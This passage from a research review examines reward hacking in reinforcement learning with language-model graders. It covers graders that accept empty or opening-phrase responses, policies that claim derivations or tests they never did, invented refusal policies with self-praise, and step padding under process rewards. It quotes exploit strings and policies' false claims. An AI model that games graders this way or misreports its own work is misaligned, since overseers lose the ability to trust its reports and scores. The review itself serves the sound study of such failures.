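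The explanation also does not account for how much the wording matters. On the same AIME problems, Qwen2.5-72B accepted "Solution" 90.9 per cent of the time and a blank space 17.9 per cent. General-verifier accepted "Thought process:" 87.0 per cent of the time and "Solution" 0.1 per cent. A grader that relied only on its own solution would accept all of these responses equally often.

A third possibility is that the grader fills in the missing answer from the reference, as the fine-tuned grader did when it read "{" as a set containing 0.3. Huang and colleagues' untrained graders may have done the same. They were not given the question in the earlier accuracy test, and if the probe also left it out, they could not have solved the problem themselves.

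Graders make a similar mistake when they have no reference answer. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* reports that its graders' failures included giving credit for claims that the response never made but the grader inferred from context. GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many incorrect credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but the types of failure occurred in nearly the same proportions for both graders.

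Giving the grader a wrong reference answer would help separate these causes. A grader that relied on its own solution would then reject an empty response, while one that took the missing answer from the reference would still accept it.

### Have newer graders fixed this?

*AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025; accepted at NeurIPS 2026) tested the same ten strings on newer open models. It counted a question as a failure if the grader accepted any of the ten strings. The table gives the percentage of failures among questions where the grader had rejected an ordinary wrong response.

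| Grader | GSM8K | MATH | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (older) | 93 | 55 | 37 |
| Qwen3-4B | 98 | 89 | 87 |
| Qwen3-30B | 98 | 83 | 82 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 92 | 61 | 42 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99 | 68 | 33 |
| general-verifier (older) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These figures are not comparable with the averages above, because if each of ten strings worked on 20 per cent of questions, independently of the others, 89 per cent of questions would have at least one string that worked. The rows are still comparable with one another, and the two Qwen3 models did worse than Qwen2.5-7B on all three collections.

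The zero acceptance rates for general-verifier contradict Zhao and colleagues, who found that it accepted "Thought process:" on most AIME problems. This may be because Zhao and colleagues used the grader's own prompt, which asks for reasoning, whereas Li and colleagues took a single-word verdict. Despite these low rates, Li and colleagues report that reward hacking persisted when general-verifier supplied the reward in training.

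A policy is more likely to add a phrase to a wrong solution than to give a response with no solution at all. Li and colleagues tested this case with other short strings, found by automated search. The average false-positive rate was 58.1 per cent for Omni-Judge, a specialised grader, and 27.5 per cent for Llama-3.2-3B. It was at most 23 per cent for the Qwen and Gemma graders, far below the rates for the same strings on their own. Most graders are evidently better at rejecting a response when it contains a wrong solution, but the added phrase can still change their verdict.

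Neither set of strings was designed to test claims of checking. Zhao and colleagues chose phrases that open a response and left closing phrases, such as statements of self-verification, to future work. Li and colleagues reused the opening phrases and tested no proprietary models. These studies therefore do not measure how often current graders accept a wrong answer because it ends with "I checked this by substitution".

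Gupta and Joshi also point out that nearly all published error rates come from fixed sets of responses, not from training. When Li and colleagues trained policies against Qwen3-30B without showing them any of the strings, five of ten runs on MATH collapsed. According to Gupta and Joshi, 88 per cent of the false positives were empty outputs, so the policies had again learned to produce something simpler than a claim of checking.

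## Have trained policies learned to claim work they did not do?

At least one trained policy has learned to claim work it did not do, against a grader that nobody had deliberately weakened. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that learned to announce a derivation and state that its response met the grading criteria, without including the derivation. Policies in other studies have praised their own responses, invented rules or used formatting to hide a missing answer. Reports of a policy claiming to have checked its answer are much rarer.

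### A policy that described a derivation instead of giving it

Wang and colleagues wanted to improve models' answers to open-ended science questions. They trained a policy from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family in two stages. First, a larger teacher model, Qwen2.5-32B, wrote four answers to each question with the rubric in view, and they fine-tuned the policy to reproduce these answers from the question alone. Then they trained the policy with a variant of GRPO, using eight responses to each question, while Qwen3-32B graded every response against the rubric.

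The rubrics reward specific content. For a question about how the pH of water depends on temperature, a response earns ten points for stating that the pH of pure water is not always 7, and nine for mentioning that water absorbs heat when it splits into ions. The reward is the share of available points earned, so a score of 1 means the grader accepted every criterion. The grader received the whole response and had to return only "true" or "false" for each criterion.

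One task was to derive a Boltzmann distribution, which gives the probability of each arrangement of a physical system, when occupied positions must lie a minimum distance apart. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, the policy listed the parts of a good answer in order and wrote that "the final Boltzmann distribution is derived" and that "The response meets the rubric criteria", but it did not provide the derivation. The grader gave this response 1.000. A policy that Wang and colleagues had prepared differently wrote out formulas for the distribution and its normalising sum, and scored 0.648.

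The first policy also claimed its answer was at least 7,000 words long. The grader could process only 8,192 tokens at once, and 7,000 English words normally take more than that, so this claim was almost certainly false too.

The sentence about meeting the criteria merely asserts correctness, and the sentence about the derivation claims work that the policy did not do. Neither is a feigned check in the strict sense, because the policy did not claim to have verified anything. But the policy earned the reward because the grader accepted a sentence about the work in place of the work itself, and the same weakness would lead a grader to reward a feigned check.

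To find out how common such claims were, the researchers searched 4,096 responses from step 600 for references to the rubric and for statements about the response's own correctness, structure or length. They then had Qwen3-32B regrade the flagged responses, this time telling it to give no credit for claims alone and to quote supporting text for each content criterion it accepted. The researchers removed credit when the quoted text was missing from the response, was only a heading, or merely asked for an answer.

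| How the policy was prepared | Responses flagged (%) | Original score | Score after regrading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's answers | 75.2 | 0.830 | 0.404 |
| On-policy distillation | 1.7 | 0.894 | 0.889 |

In on-policy distillation, the policy writes its own response, and the teacher, which has the rubric, gives next-token probabilities at each point. Training moves the policy's probabilities towards the teacher's, so the policy never has to copy a complete answer from the teacher.

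Most of the fine-tuned policy's drop in score came from the second grading, which lowered the average to 0.422. Checking the quotations lowered it only a little further. The unflagged responses kept their original scores, so the flagged ones must have lost an average of about 0.57 points.

The original reward also gave this policy little signal for improvement. In 41.2 per cent of the groups, all eight responses received full credit, so the rubric reward could not favour a response that included the derivation over one that only mentioned it. Other parts of the reward, such as a penalty for excessive length, could still differ within those groups.

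### How far can the regraded score be trusted?

The phrase search alone would not show reward hacking, because a complete and correct answer can also end by stating that it meets the criteria. Regrading separates the two cases, but the regrader was the same model with a stricter prompt. Requiring quotations might also lower the scores of honest responses, for instance when the evidence for a criterion is spread over several paragraphs.

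The distilled policy's steady score does not settle this question. Only 1.7 per cent of its responses went through the second grading, so its average could have fallen by at most 0.017, even if all of those responses had gone from full credit to none. The steady score shows that the policy seldom used the flagged phrases, but not how its other responses would have scored under the stricter prompt.

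Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini grade every response on a separate set of 500 science questions, again with instructions to discount unsupported claims. The fine-tuned policies still scored lower than the distilled ones, but the gap was much smaller: 0.682 against 0.735 for the models with 3 billion parameters, and 0.815 against 0.829 for those with 7 billion. The responses may come from different points in training. GPT-4o-mini also removed credit less readily, because its instructions allowed this only when it was highly confident that a response had replaced content with claims. Both graders scored the distilled policies higher, but the size of the gap depends heavily on which grader is used.

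### Where did the claims come from?

The researchers suggest that the claims entered through fine-tuning. The teacher was given the rubric and instructed to maximise the total score, so its answers may have included claims of meeting the criteria as well as real content, and the policy would have learned to reproduce both. Once reinforcement learning began, the grader scored the claims as evidence, and the updates made them more common. Under distillation, the policy had fewer complete sentences containing such claims to imitate.

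This account fits the theory of how exploits spread, because fine-tuning on answers that contain even a few such claims could introduce the exploit.

It remains a hypothesis because Wang and colleagues did not test it directly. They do not report how many such claims the teacher's answers contained, and they did not fine-tune a policy on the same answers with the claims removed. The teacher was also told not to mention the rubric or the scoring, so its answers should rarely have referred to the rubric. The two policies differed in other ways too. In the group's experiments on health questions, for example, fine-tuned policies produced less varied text than distilled ones, which may have made it harder for the fine-tuned policies to find better answers during reinforcement learning.

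A second run provides some indirect evidence. The teacher's prompt in this run asked for a complete answer and did not mention maximising a score. The fine-tuned policy learned a different exploit, writing instructions for an answer instead of the answer itself. Asked why solid-state drives do not need defragmentation, it told the reader to "Provide a quantitative example" of wear and to discuss the effect on performance. It did neither itself, but the grader awarded all 30 points.

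By step 896, 42.6 per cent of this policy's responses contained at least five bullet points that began with words like "Discuss" or "Provide". Regrading lowered its average score from 0.677 to 0.362. Such an outline openly leaves the work to someone else, so it neither checks anything nor claims success. The change of exploit suggests that the teacher's instructions influence which exploit a policy finds, but there was only one run of each kind, so chance could also explain the difference. In both runs, the grader was equally prone to accept a mention of content as the content itself.

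Self-praise had appeared in rubric-based training before. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* cites an observation by He and colleagues that policies wrote long evaluations of their own responses to fool the grader. The policies asserted success, but the account does not mention claims of specific checks. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists "self-certification" among the biases of language-model judges. Researchers can also build this bias into a grader on purpose.

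### Do graders that reason catch these claims?

Qwen3-32B had to give its verdicts without explaining them, so a grader that reasoned first might have noticed the missing derivation. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of grader on general requests, such as essays and advice. They treated GPT-OSS-120B's scores, from 0 to 9, as the standard and trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce them. Some of these graders gave a score directly. Others first wrote out their reasoning, which they had learned to do from examples of GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning.

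When a direct judge supplied the reward, the policy's training reward approached the maximum while its reference grade from GPT-OSS-120B collapsed. When a reasoning judge with 4 or 8 billion parameters supplied the reward, the reference grade rose too, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then rapidly. Judged by that grade alone, the reasoning judges had stopped the policy from gaining reward while getting worse.

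The researchers then read 100 responses from the best of these policies, trained from Llama-3.1-8B, and all of them used the same trick. In one, the user asked for at least 350 words on habits that lead to success. The model refused, citing a "platform policy" against writing text. It marked the end of its response, then added a comment that the response had "correctly refused the task, gave a clear reason, and offered alternatives". It then made up the text of this platform policy, including a ban on 350-word essays, and said several more times that the refusal was right.

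In its reasoning, GPT-OSS-120B repeated the invented policy as if it were real. It judged the refusal correct, reported no adversarial content and gave the response a 9, although its prompt had warned it to look for text crafted to win a high score. The researchers tried several more prompts aimed at this trick, and none worked.

The policy's self-assessment asserts correctness without support, as though a grader had already reached a verdict. It does not claim that the work was done, because the policy said openly that it would not write the essay. The policy also included an invented rule and a false end marker, so the responses do not show how much the assertion contributed to the score.

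The trick probably worked on the reference grader because the training judge had learned from that grader's reasoning. Liu and colleagues also trained reasoning judges without examples of that reasoning, using only a reward for matching GPT-OSS-120B's scores. Policies trained with these judges got undeserved high scores from them but not from GPT-OSS-120B. A training judge that closely imitates the reference grader may share its weaknesses, in which case a policy that exploits them will raise both grades.

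Agreement on ordinary responses did not predict this. A direct judge with 14 billion parameters agreed with GPT-OSS-120B slightly more closely than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did (0.88 against 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the policies trained with the two judges had opposite results on the reference grade.

The exploit also worked on a grader that was not used in training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which OpenAI's GPT-4.1 compared each response with one from Gemini 2.0 Flash, the Llama policy scored 89.6 per cent, higher than several much larger models, including Gemini 2.5. It scored 39.1 per cent on the benchmark's harder technical questions.

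### The nearest thing to a feigned check

In a further experiment, Liu and colleagues used a reasoning judge that compared responses in pairs. Each response's reward was the share of the others in its group that it beat. The resulting policy scored 90.8 per cent on creative writing and 86.2 per cent on the harder questions, close to OpenAI's o3 on both.

One of its printed responses answers a request for a Python program that takes a screenshot from a video every ten seconds. Under the heading "Verification Status", the policy wrote "tested on macOS Python 3.10". The policy generated its response directly as text, and the training as described gave it no way to run a program. The code also uses the MoviePy library and calls a `screenshot` function that MoviePy's video clips do not have, so it would probably have stopped with an error on the first frame.

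This fully counts as a feigned check because the policy reported a specific test that did not take place. But it is a single example, and the researchers did not count how often the policy made such claims. They did not list false test reports among the patterns they noticed, which were fake end markers, invented requirements and repeated praise.

There is also no evidence that the claim raised the grade. Later in the same response, the policy rewrote the user's request to require exactly two headings, a particular script and the word "done" at the end, then met these requirements. GPT-4.1 treated them as the user's own. In its printed verdict, it criticized the competing response for ignoring them and praised the policy's response for following them exactly. The verdict does not mention the claimed test. The policy could have picked up the phrase from people who post code online with a note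 about where they tested it, and reinforcement learning could have reinforced it along with the text that did earn the reward.

### Formatting and unfinished code

Two other policies fooled graders that had a reference answer. In *When the Judge Gets Played* (2026), Jinyan Su describes one that arose by accident in one of 16 training runs. That run trained Qwen3-4B on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions that require several pieces of information, with GPT-4o grading each response against the known answer. At around step 400, the share of responses that GPT-4o accepted began to climb from about 30 per cent to about 95. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions not used in training, the share rose from about 5 per cent to about 95.

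Su checked whether the accepted responses contained the reference answer. On a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training, GPT-4o accepted 31.3 per cent of the responses, but only 6.7 per cent contained the answer or its main words, compared with 8.0 per cent for the untrained model. Su does not explain the difference between 31 and 95 per cent. When GPT-4o graded the same responses five times, its acceptance rate varied by only about two points, so the errors were consistent.

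The policy had learned to write longer answers with headings, bold text and bullet points. On HotpotQA, 59 per cent of its responses used headings, and 55 per cent included a section of invented "Key context". Su does not report that the policy claimed to have checked anything. The invented context is closer to padding, but worse, because it presents made-up facts as background.

To test whether the style was responsible, Su had GPT-4o reformat responses from several models without changing their content, then graded them again. The acceptance rate for the untrained model's SimpleQA answers rose from 5.3 to 17.3 per cent. The hacked policy's rate rose 10 points on SimpleQA but fell 4 on HotpotQA. When a stronger model did the reformatting, the untrained model's rate rose to 20.0 per cent, and the hacked policy's fell slightly on both sets.

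These results support Su's explanation, but some of the gain could be real, because a capable model that rewrites an answer may also correct it. Su does not report how many of the reformatted answers contained the reference answer.

Su later replaced the long grading prompt with a five-line prompt that asks only whether the two answers are equivalent, and has not seen the exploit since. The other 15 runs had not shown the exploit under the old prompt either, so its absence since the change is weak evidence that the new prompt prevents it.

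The strings of code that overwhelmed the judge in *Gaia2* come closer to a claim of work. In the published example, the agent had to name the contact with whom the user had the most calendar events. It told the user that it could now count the events for each contact and introduced its findings with "Here's what I found". It then wrote a tangle of conditional statements, of the kind a program uses to fill in a template, with no name in it. The agent announced a count that it never supplied, but it did not claim to have verified the result. The example does not show whether the opening sentence helped to fool the judge.

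### Does this carry over to mathematics with reference answers?

The table sets these cases beside the two from earlier sections in which policies exploited graders that compared short answers with a reference.

| Policy trained by | Did the grader have a reference answer? | What the policy learned to write |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, first run | No | Claims that the work was done and met the rubric |
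| Wang and colleagues, second run | No | Instructions for writing an answer |
| Liu and colleagues, scoring judge | No | A refusal, an invented policy and self-praise |
| Liu and colleagues, comparing judge | No | Invented requirements and self-praise |
| *Gaia2* developers | Yes | Template code |
| Su | Yes | Headings, lists and invented context |
| Zhao and colleagues | Yes | An opening phrase and nothing else |
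| Huang and colleagues | Yes | A lone brace or random characters |

Three of the four policies graded without a reference answer learned to assert their own success, while none of the four graded against one did. A plausible reason is that a rubric criterion describes a property, such as "derives the partition function", so a sentence claiming that property closely resembles the criterion. A reference answer is a value, such as π/4, which the sentence "this answer is correct" does not resemble. The pattern may not hold, because there are only eight cases and they are the ones researchers happened to notice.

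A grader that receives only the extracted answer also leaves little room for claims about the work. A reference answer still did not prevent exploitation in the last four cases, but it may change the form of the exploit.

False claims of work are a more realistic risk in mathematics when the grader has to judge the reasoning itself. Wang and colleagues' policy did this on a mathematical task, writing that it had derived the Boltzmann distribution when the derivation was missing. A grader of proofs would face the same problem, because no short answer can show whether the argument is there. A policy could write that it has verified the base case and the inductive step without doing either.

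The risk also rises if the grader isn't given a problem's reference answer. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) trained Gemma-3-12B on GSM8K, with the model itself judging whether its answers were right. The table shows the results on 256 new problems for each of five runs, before and after one round of training.

| Run | Accepted by the judge (%) | Actually correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.2 → 81.3 | 24.2 → 23.4 |
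| 2 | 65.6 → 86.3 | 24.2 → 23.4 |
| 3 | 65.2 → 59.8 | 24.2 → 23.0 |
| 4 | 65.2 → 81.6 | 24.2 → 25.4 |
| 5 | 65.2 → 64.1 | 24.2 → 24.2 |

In three runs, the judge accepted many more answers although the policy had become no better at mathematics. The wrong answers also convinced a different model more often; in the first run, the share that Qwen3-4B accepted rose from 34.5 to 61.7 per cent. Training therefore made wrong solutions more persuasive, but something other than claims of checking may have persuaded the judges.

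Removing the reference answer does not always lead to this result. Aggarwal and colleagues' policies still became more accurate without one, but their scores do not measure whether the policies also learned to claim checks they had not done.

Wang and colleagues found that their better policy wrote longer science answers than GPT-5. They noticed checks of units and final expressions in the extra material, but did not test whether those checks could have caught a mistake.

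### False reports of work by released models

In April 2025, the research organisation Transluce reported in *Investigating Truthfulness in a Pre-Release o3 Model* that an early version of OpenAI's o3 repeatedly claimed to have run code, although it had no tool for doing so in these tests. In one conversation, it claimed to have used a laptop outside the chat. Transluce suggested several possible causes. Training that rewards only correct final answers might encourage a model to bluff when it cannot solve a problem. The model also lost access to its earlier reasoning during a conversation, so it may have had no record to consult when a user asked how it had reached a result. Transluce had no access to the training and could not test either idea.

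Two 2026 studies discussed earlier, the audit of environmental-science calculations and *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, describe the same behaviour in later systems, but neither traces it to a model grader. The developers' training records could show whether such claims became more common once a model grader supplied the reward, but no published account has established this for a released model.

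## When does added reasoning become padding for the grader?

A missing derivation or an empty log can expose a model's false claim to have done some work. Padding is harder to recognise because every sentence in it may be true, and a solution may also be long for a good reason, such as covering another case or redoing a doubtful calculation. To tell padding from useful reasoning, researchers need to know how much the added material improves the answer and how much it raises the grade.

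For problems with a known answer, *Promoting Efficient Reasoning with Verifiable Stepwise Reward* (2025) measures how much each reasoning step improves accuracy. It cuts the chain of thought after each step, has the model produce several answers from that point, and calculates the share that are right. If four of eight answers are right before a step and six of eight are right after it, the step raised accuracy by 25 percentage points. A real check of a correct result may leave accuracy unchanged, so a step with no gain isn't necessarily padding.

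This test doesn't work for an explanation of a decision that is already fixed. In that case, researchers need to know which reasons actually bear on the decision.

### A task with a known set of reasons

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* uses a task in which the policy, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, explains why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a software agent's request to use a tool. Each request has ten features, such as the tool, the user's role and the number of earlier violations. The features can combine in only 124,416 ways, so a program can work out the decision in every case and compute the reasons for it exactly.

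Suppose the only rule blocks interns from sending credentials. If an intern tries to send credentials, the request stays blocked whatever the other eight features are. The role and the credentials are therefore a sufficient reason for the decision. The reason is also minimal, because neither feature would be enough alone. Under more complicated rules, a decision can have several minimal reasons.

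A second program lists the features that an explanation cites. If E is the set of cited features, U is the set of features that appear in any minimal reason, and m is one minimal reason, then the explanation's precision p, recall r and faithfulness F are

$$p = \frac{|E \cap U|}{|E|}, \qquad r = \max_m \frac{|E \cap m|}{|m|}, \qquad F = \frac{2pr}{p+r}$$

The exact reward is F, minus penalties for excessive length or for naming the wrong decision.

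In one explanation from late in training, the policy wrote that the rules had blocked an unauthenticated intern with read scope from emailing personal data and credentials to a public web domain, and that the intern had two earlier violations. The explanation cited eight features: role, authentication, scope, tool, personal data, credentials, domain and violations. Only three of them were relevant to the decision, so p is 3/8. Those three included a complete minimal reason, so r is 1 and F is about 0.55. If the policy had cited only those three, F would have been 1.

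The other five features described the request correctly. They were padding because the policy presented them as reasons for a decision that did not depend on them.

### What did each reward teach?

The researchers trained copies of the policy for 150 steps, with eight explanations per request and a comparison within each group, as in GRPO. Some runs used the exact reward. The others used one of seven versions that the researchers had deliberately degraded:

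- The sufficiency reward measures how far the cited features fix the decision when the other features vary.
- The recall-only reward leaves out precision.
- The outcome-only reward depends on whether the explanation names the correct decision.
- A noisy reward adds random errors to the list of cited features.
- A coarse reward treats certain related features as interchangeable.
- An outdated reward is missing one of the access rules.
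- A judge reward uses a language model to list the cited features.

Once the cited features determine the decision, citing more features cannot lower the sufficiency reward. Likewise, adding anything to a complete reason does not change the recall-only reward. The explanation that cited eight features earned the full sufficiency reward of 1.00, as it would have with only the three relevant ones.

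All runs started from the same fine-tuned policy, which had a faithfulness of 0.731 on requests under rules not used in training. The table shows each trained policy's faithfulness on 96 such requests, and how the average number of features and words changed from the first 20 training steps to the last 20.

| Reward | Faithfulness after training | Features cited | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, run 1 | 0.838 | 5.3 → 3.9 | 65 → 54 |
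| Exact, run 2 | 0.905 | 4.0 → 3.8 | 67 → 50 |
| Sufficiency, run 1 | 0.667 | 6.0 → 7.5 | 65 → 57 |
| Sufficiency, run 2 | 0.639 | 5.1 → 8.6 | 68 → 58 |
| Recall-only | 0.692 | 6.1 → 7.4 | 70 → 60 |
| Outcome-only | 0.714 | 6.2 → 4.6 | 73 → 54 |
| Judge | 0.865 | 5.3 → 4.2 | 70 → 51 |

The exact reward raised faithfulness to a mean of 0.871. In the first sufficiency run, faithfulness fell to 0.667, but the same explanations scored 0.940 on the sufficiency reward. The recall-only policy's explanations scored 0.974 on the reward it was trained on and 0.692 on the exact one. The researchers had built these weaknesses into the rewards, but nobody had shown the policy how to exploit them. Random errors also lowered faithfulness when they affected 15 per cent or more of the features, but the policies trained with them did not start citing many more features.

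Length would not have revealed the padding. In the first run of each kind, explanations shrank from 65 to 54 words under the exact reward and from 65 to 57 under the sufficiency reward, even though they included more irrelevant features. The policy had little room to write more, though, because the prompt asked for two to four sentences and generation stopped at 220 tokens. The experiment shows that padding can grow without added length, but not that it usually does.

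### Why did the language model judge do no harm?

The policy trained with the judge finished at 0.865, about the same as the policies trained with the exact reward. This seems to contradict the cases where language model graders accepted empty or invented responses. At the start of training, the judge's scores averaged 0.884 when the true average was 0.731, and the researchers informally expected the policy to exploit the inflated scores.

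But only differences within a group affect the update, and the judge usually ranked the explanations correctly. In the researchers' audit, the judge ranked the worse of two explanations higher about 9 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for the sufficiency reward.

The judge also had a much narrower job than most model graders. It was a Claude Haiku model that only listed the features an explanation cited, and a program then compared this list with the true reasons. If the explanation cited an irrelevant feature and the judge listed it, precision fell and the policy lost reward. A sentence like "I have checked this against the rules" would have added nothing to the list. The Qwen3-32B grader that accepted an absent Boltzmann derivation had to decide whether the response met each criterion, so the response's wording could influence the verdict. The evidence that the Haiku judge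 was harmless also comes from a single training run.

### How far do these results reach?

The researchers repeated the comparison with a second implementation of the training program, using Qwen3-4B and another small model, Phi-3.5-mini. The sufficiency reward produced less faithful explanations than the exact reward in all ten comparisons, but the difference exceeded two standard errors in only seven. Faithfulness was lower by between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original runs. In further tests, neither the number of trained parameters nor the numerical precision explained this discrepancy. The researchers therefore claim only that the padding recurs, not that a given flaw does a predictable amount of damage.

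They also trained on real, publicly available access rules, but the task was too easy. Even with the exact reward, 85 of 150 steps produced no update because all the explanations in the group scored the same. None of the measured losses was distinguishable from zero.

The original policy trained with the sufficiency reward still padded when tested on real rules instead. Its recall was 0.965 and its precision 0.702, yet its combined score of 0.779 was the highest of the six models compared. The differences in combined score were within the margin of error, but the result shows that a score balancing precision and recall can hide padding when citing nearly everything lowers precision only slightly.

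The method requires rules for which a program can check every case. The largest models had about 4 billion parameters. The "true" score also relies on a program to identify which features the text cites, and the researchers audited that program with a language model rather than with people. In most mathematical reasoning, no program can list every relevant step, so researchers have to judge padding less directly.

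### Does a wordier step score higher?

A process reward model scores each step of a solution separately, so padding in the reasoning can affect the reward. Findings conflict on whether these models give longer steps higher scores just for being longer.

In *CoLD*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) lengthened reasoning steps without changing their meaning, either by duplicating text or by having a language model rewrite them more wordily. The process reward model consistently scored the longer versions higher. The researchers then corrected several such models for length and used them to choose the best of 16 solutions to each problem. With a Qwen process reward model on MATH500, the chosen solutions became about 44 per cent shorter, while accuracy rose from 45 to 49 per cent. Much of the extra length in the solutions chosen by the uncorrected model evidently did not improve accuracy.

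Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, found almost no such preference. Making steps wordier lowered the average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, by 0.01 for a Qwen process reward model and 0.03 for a Skywork one. The studies used different rewriting methods and largely different graders, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

*LUCID* (2026) reports the opposite bias in a general-purpose grader. GPT-5-mini rated steps of more than 200 characters as correct about 30 percentage points less often than they were, compared with 7 to 10 points for shorter steps. Part of the difference is because long steps tend to come late in a solution, where the grader was harsher. It underrated restatements near the end the most, by 44 points, and also underrated late checks of complex results. A grader with this bias would discourage real checks as well as padding.

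Ordinary rewording is a mild test, because a policy in training can search for whatever wording raises its score. Tiwari and colleagues simulated this search by using the grader's gradients to find 100 tokens to append to wrong solutions. The tokens were mostly formatting and connecting words such as "Therefore" and "Thus". Appending them to wrong solutions to new problems raised the average score from 0.305 to 0.924 with the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork grader, but only from 0.320 to 0.377 with the 7-billion-parameter version. The same approach failed against the Qwen grader.

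### Why do some policies add steps and others remove them?

The type of padding depends partly on how the step scores combine into a reward. Suppose a wrong solution has three sound steps that score 0.9 each and one faulty step that scores 0.1. The table shows what happens if the policy adds six trivial but correct steps, or replaces the whole solution with one harmless remark that scores 0.9.

| Reward | Original solution | Six trivial steps added | One harmless remark |
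|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the scores | 2.8 | 8.2 | 0.9 |
| Average score | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Lowest score | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Adding up the step scores rewards extra steps, while using only the lowest step score rewards avoiding any statement that could be wrong. Averaging the scores can reward both. Published training runs include examples of each.

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with their own process reward model. When each step's reward included the sum of the later steps' scores, the policy learned to write about how it would approach a problem without solving it. Planning steps scored well, while attempts at a solution risked a low score. Training collapsed at step 25, and the policy's average score on five benchmarks fell from 39.5 before training to about 30 by step 80.

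Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) found in *ScalePRM* that when 40 per cent of a policy's reward was the share of steps marked correct, the policy split simple operations into many small steps that were easy to get right. Three correct steps and one mistake give a share of 75 per cent, but splitting the correct work into nine steps raises the share to 90 per cent without changing the mathematics. When another reward divided each step's score by the number of steps, the policy put its whole solution into one step.

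Before they restricted the format, Rahman and colleagues also found a policy that padded its answer with an unrelated problem it had already solved. The grader judged the appended problem instead of the assigned one and gave a perfect score, while accuracy on test problems fell almost to zero. Checking the steps of the appended solution would not have exposed the substitution, because that solution was correct.

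Other policies repeated themselves. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model learned to judge responses and was rewarded when its criticisms matched those written by people. When the reward measured only recall, the model wrote too many criticisms, much as the recall-only policy had cited too many features. The researchers then added precision to the score. After longer training, the model repeated identical criticisms, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell. Precision penalises irrelevant criticisms, but repeating a relevant one can still earn credit if the grader doesn't detect the repetition. *Chart-RVR* (2025), which trained models to reason about charts and rewarded length, also reports identical, redundant steps.

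### When the policy removes the content

Tiwari and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on competition problems with two process reward models. One of them, the Qwen grader, looks for the first error, and the reward was the lowest score given to any step. Within 100 training steps, the reward reached its maximum and accuracy fell to zero. The policy answered every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The policy in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* sometimes wrote almost the same sentence.

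Taking the lowest score can still delay exploitation. With this method, Cheng and colleagues' policy improved to an average of 49.3 on the benchmarks, but from training step 270 the reward rose while correctness dropped sharply. The policy had begun to give empty responses or irrelevant ones such as "Thank you." The grader scores each step without access to what follows, so it could not penalise the policy for stopping there.

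With the Skywork grader, which estimates the chance that a solution will succeed, Tiwari and colleagues' policy instead wrote elaborate but faulty reasoning. The reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4 per cent. To find out how much of the gain came from style, they had a language model rephrase the trained policy's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The untrained policy's average score was 0.246 and the trained policy's was 0.641, but rephrasing lowered the latter to 0.472. The style therefore accounts for

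$$\frac{0.641 - 0.472}{0.641 - 0.246} \approx 0.43$$

or 43 per cent of the gain. The remaining 57 per cent is not necessarily better reasoning, since accuracy barely moved. Rephrasing had lowered scores by only 0.02 on average when the researchers tested ordinary solutions with the larger Skywork grader. Training may have found a style to which the grader was unusually sensitive, although the smaller grader may simply have been more sensitive to wording in general.

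*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) reported unnecessary steps and nonsensical text under a process reward model. A survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), cites several cases in which policies wrote many superfluous steps or very few, without becoming more accurate.

Rewarding steps does not always have this effect. In Rahman and colleagues' main comparison, the most successful grader explained its judgement of each step, but only its final verdict determined the reward. The policy trained with it averaged 47.4 per cent on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.9 per cent for one trained against known answers. Cheng and colleagues also point out that a preference for backtracking and verification can be useful because these patterns can improve reasoning.

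Even real checking can become excessive. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes a video-editing agent that received extra reward for behaviours such as inspecting footage and reflecting on its work. After update 30, this process reward kept rising while the reward for the finished result fell. The agent kept calling tools to gather evidence, which used up the steps it needed to finish the task, and it often stopped before producing a final result.

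### What if the grader receives only the final answer?

A grader that receives only the final answer cannot reward padding in the reasoning. The policy can still pad the answer, as Huang and colleagues' policy did with random characters.

Reasoning can also grow longer for reasons unrelated to the grade. The version of GRPO that Rahman and colleagues used divides each response's contribution to the update by the response's length. A wrong response with an advantage of −1 therefore contributes −0.002 per token if it has 500 tokens, but only −0.0002 if it has 5,000. Training discourages each token of the longer response less, even though both responses received the same reward. This extra length isn't padding in the sense used here, because it doesn't raise the grade.

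The outcome-only run in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* is the closest available test. By the end, the policy cited fewer features and wrote fewer words, so it had not started padding. But it had no incentive to remove irrelevant reasons. One explanation received full reward although only two of the four features it cited were relevant to the decision. The prompt had already stated the decision, so nearly every response named it correctly, and 137 of the 150 steps produced no update. In ordinary mathematics the policy has to find the answer, so this run is weak evidence of how reasoning would change there.

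Cheng and colleagues saw a more damaging result when they combined process rewards with a check of the final answer on a tenth of the problems. For 360 steps, no highly repetitive response passed the answer check. At step 361 some did, and training collapsed within five updates. They tried giving these responses no reward for their correct answers, but the policy learned to repeat itself in ways that their measure of repetition missed. They had also doubled the weight of the process rewards in this run, so the answer check may not have been the only cause.

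## How can the behaviour be noticed during training?

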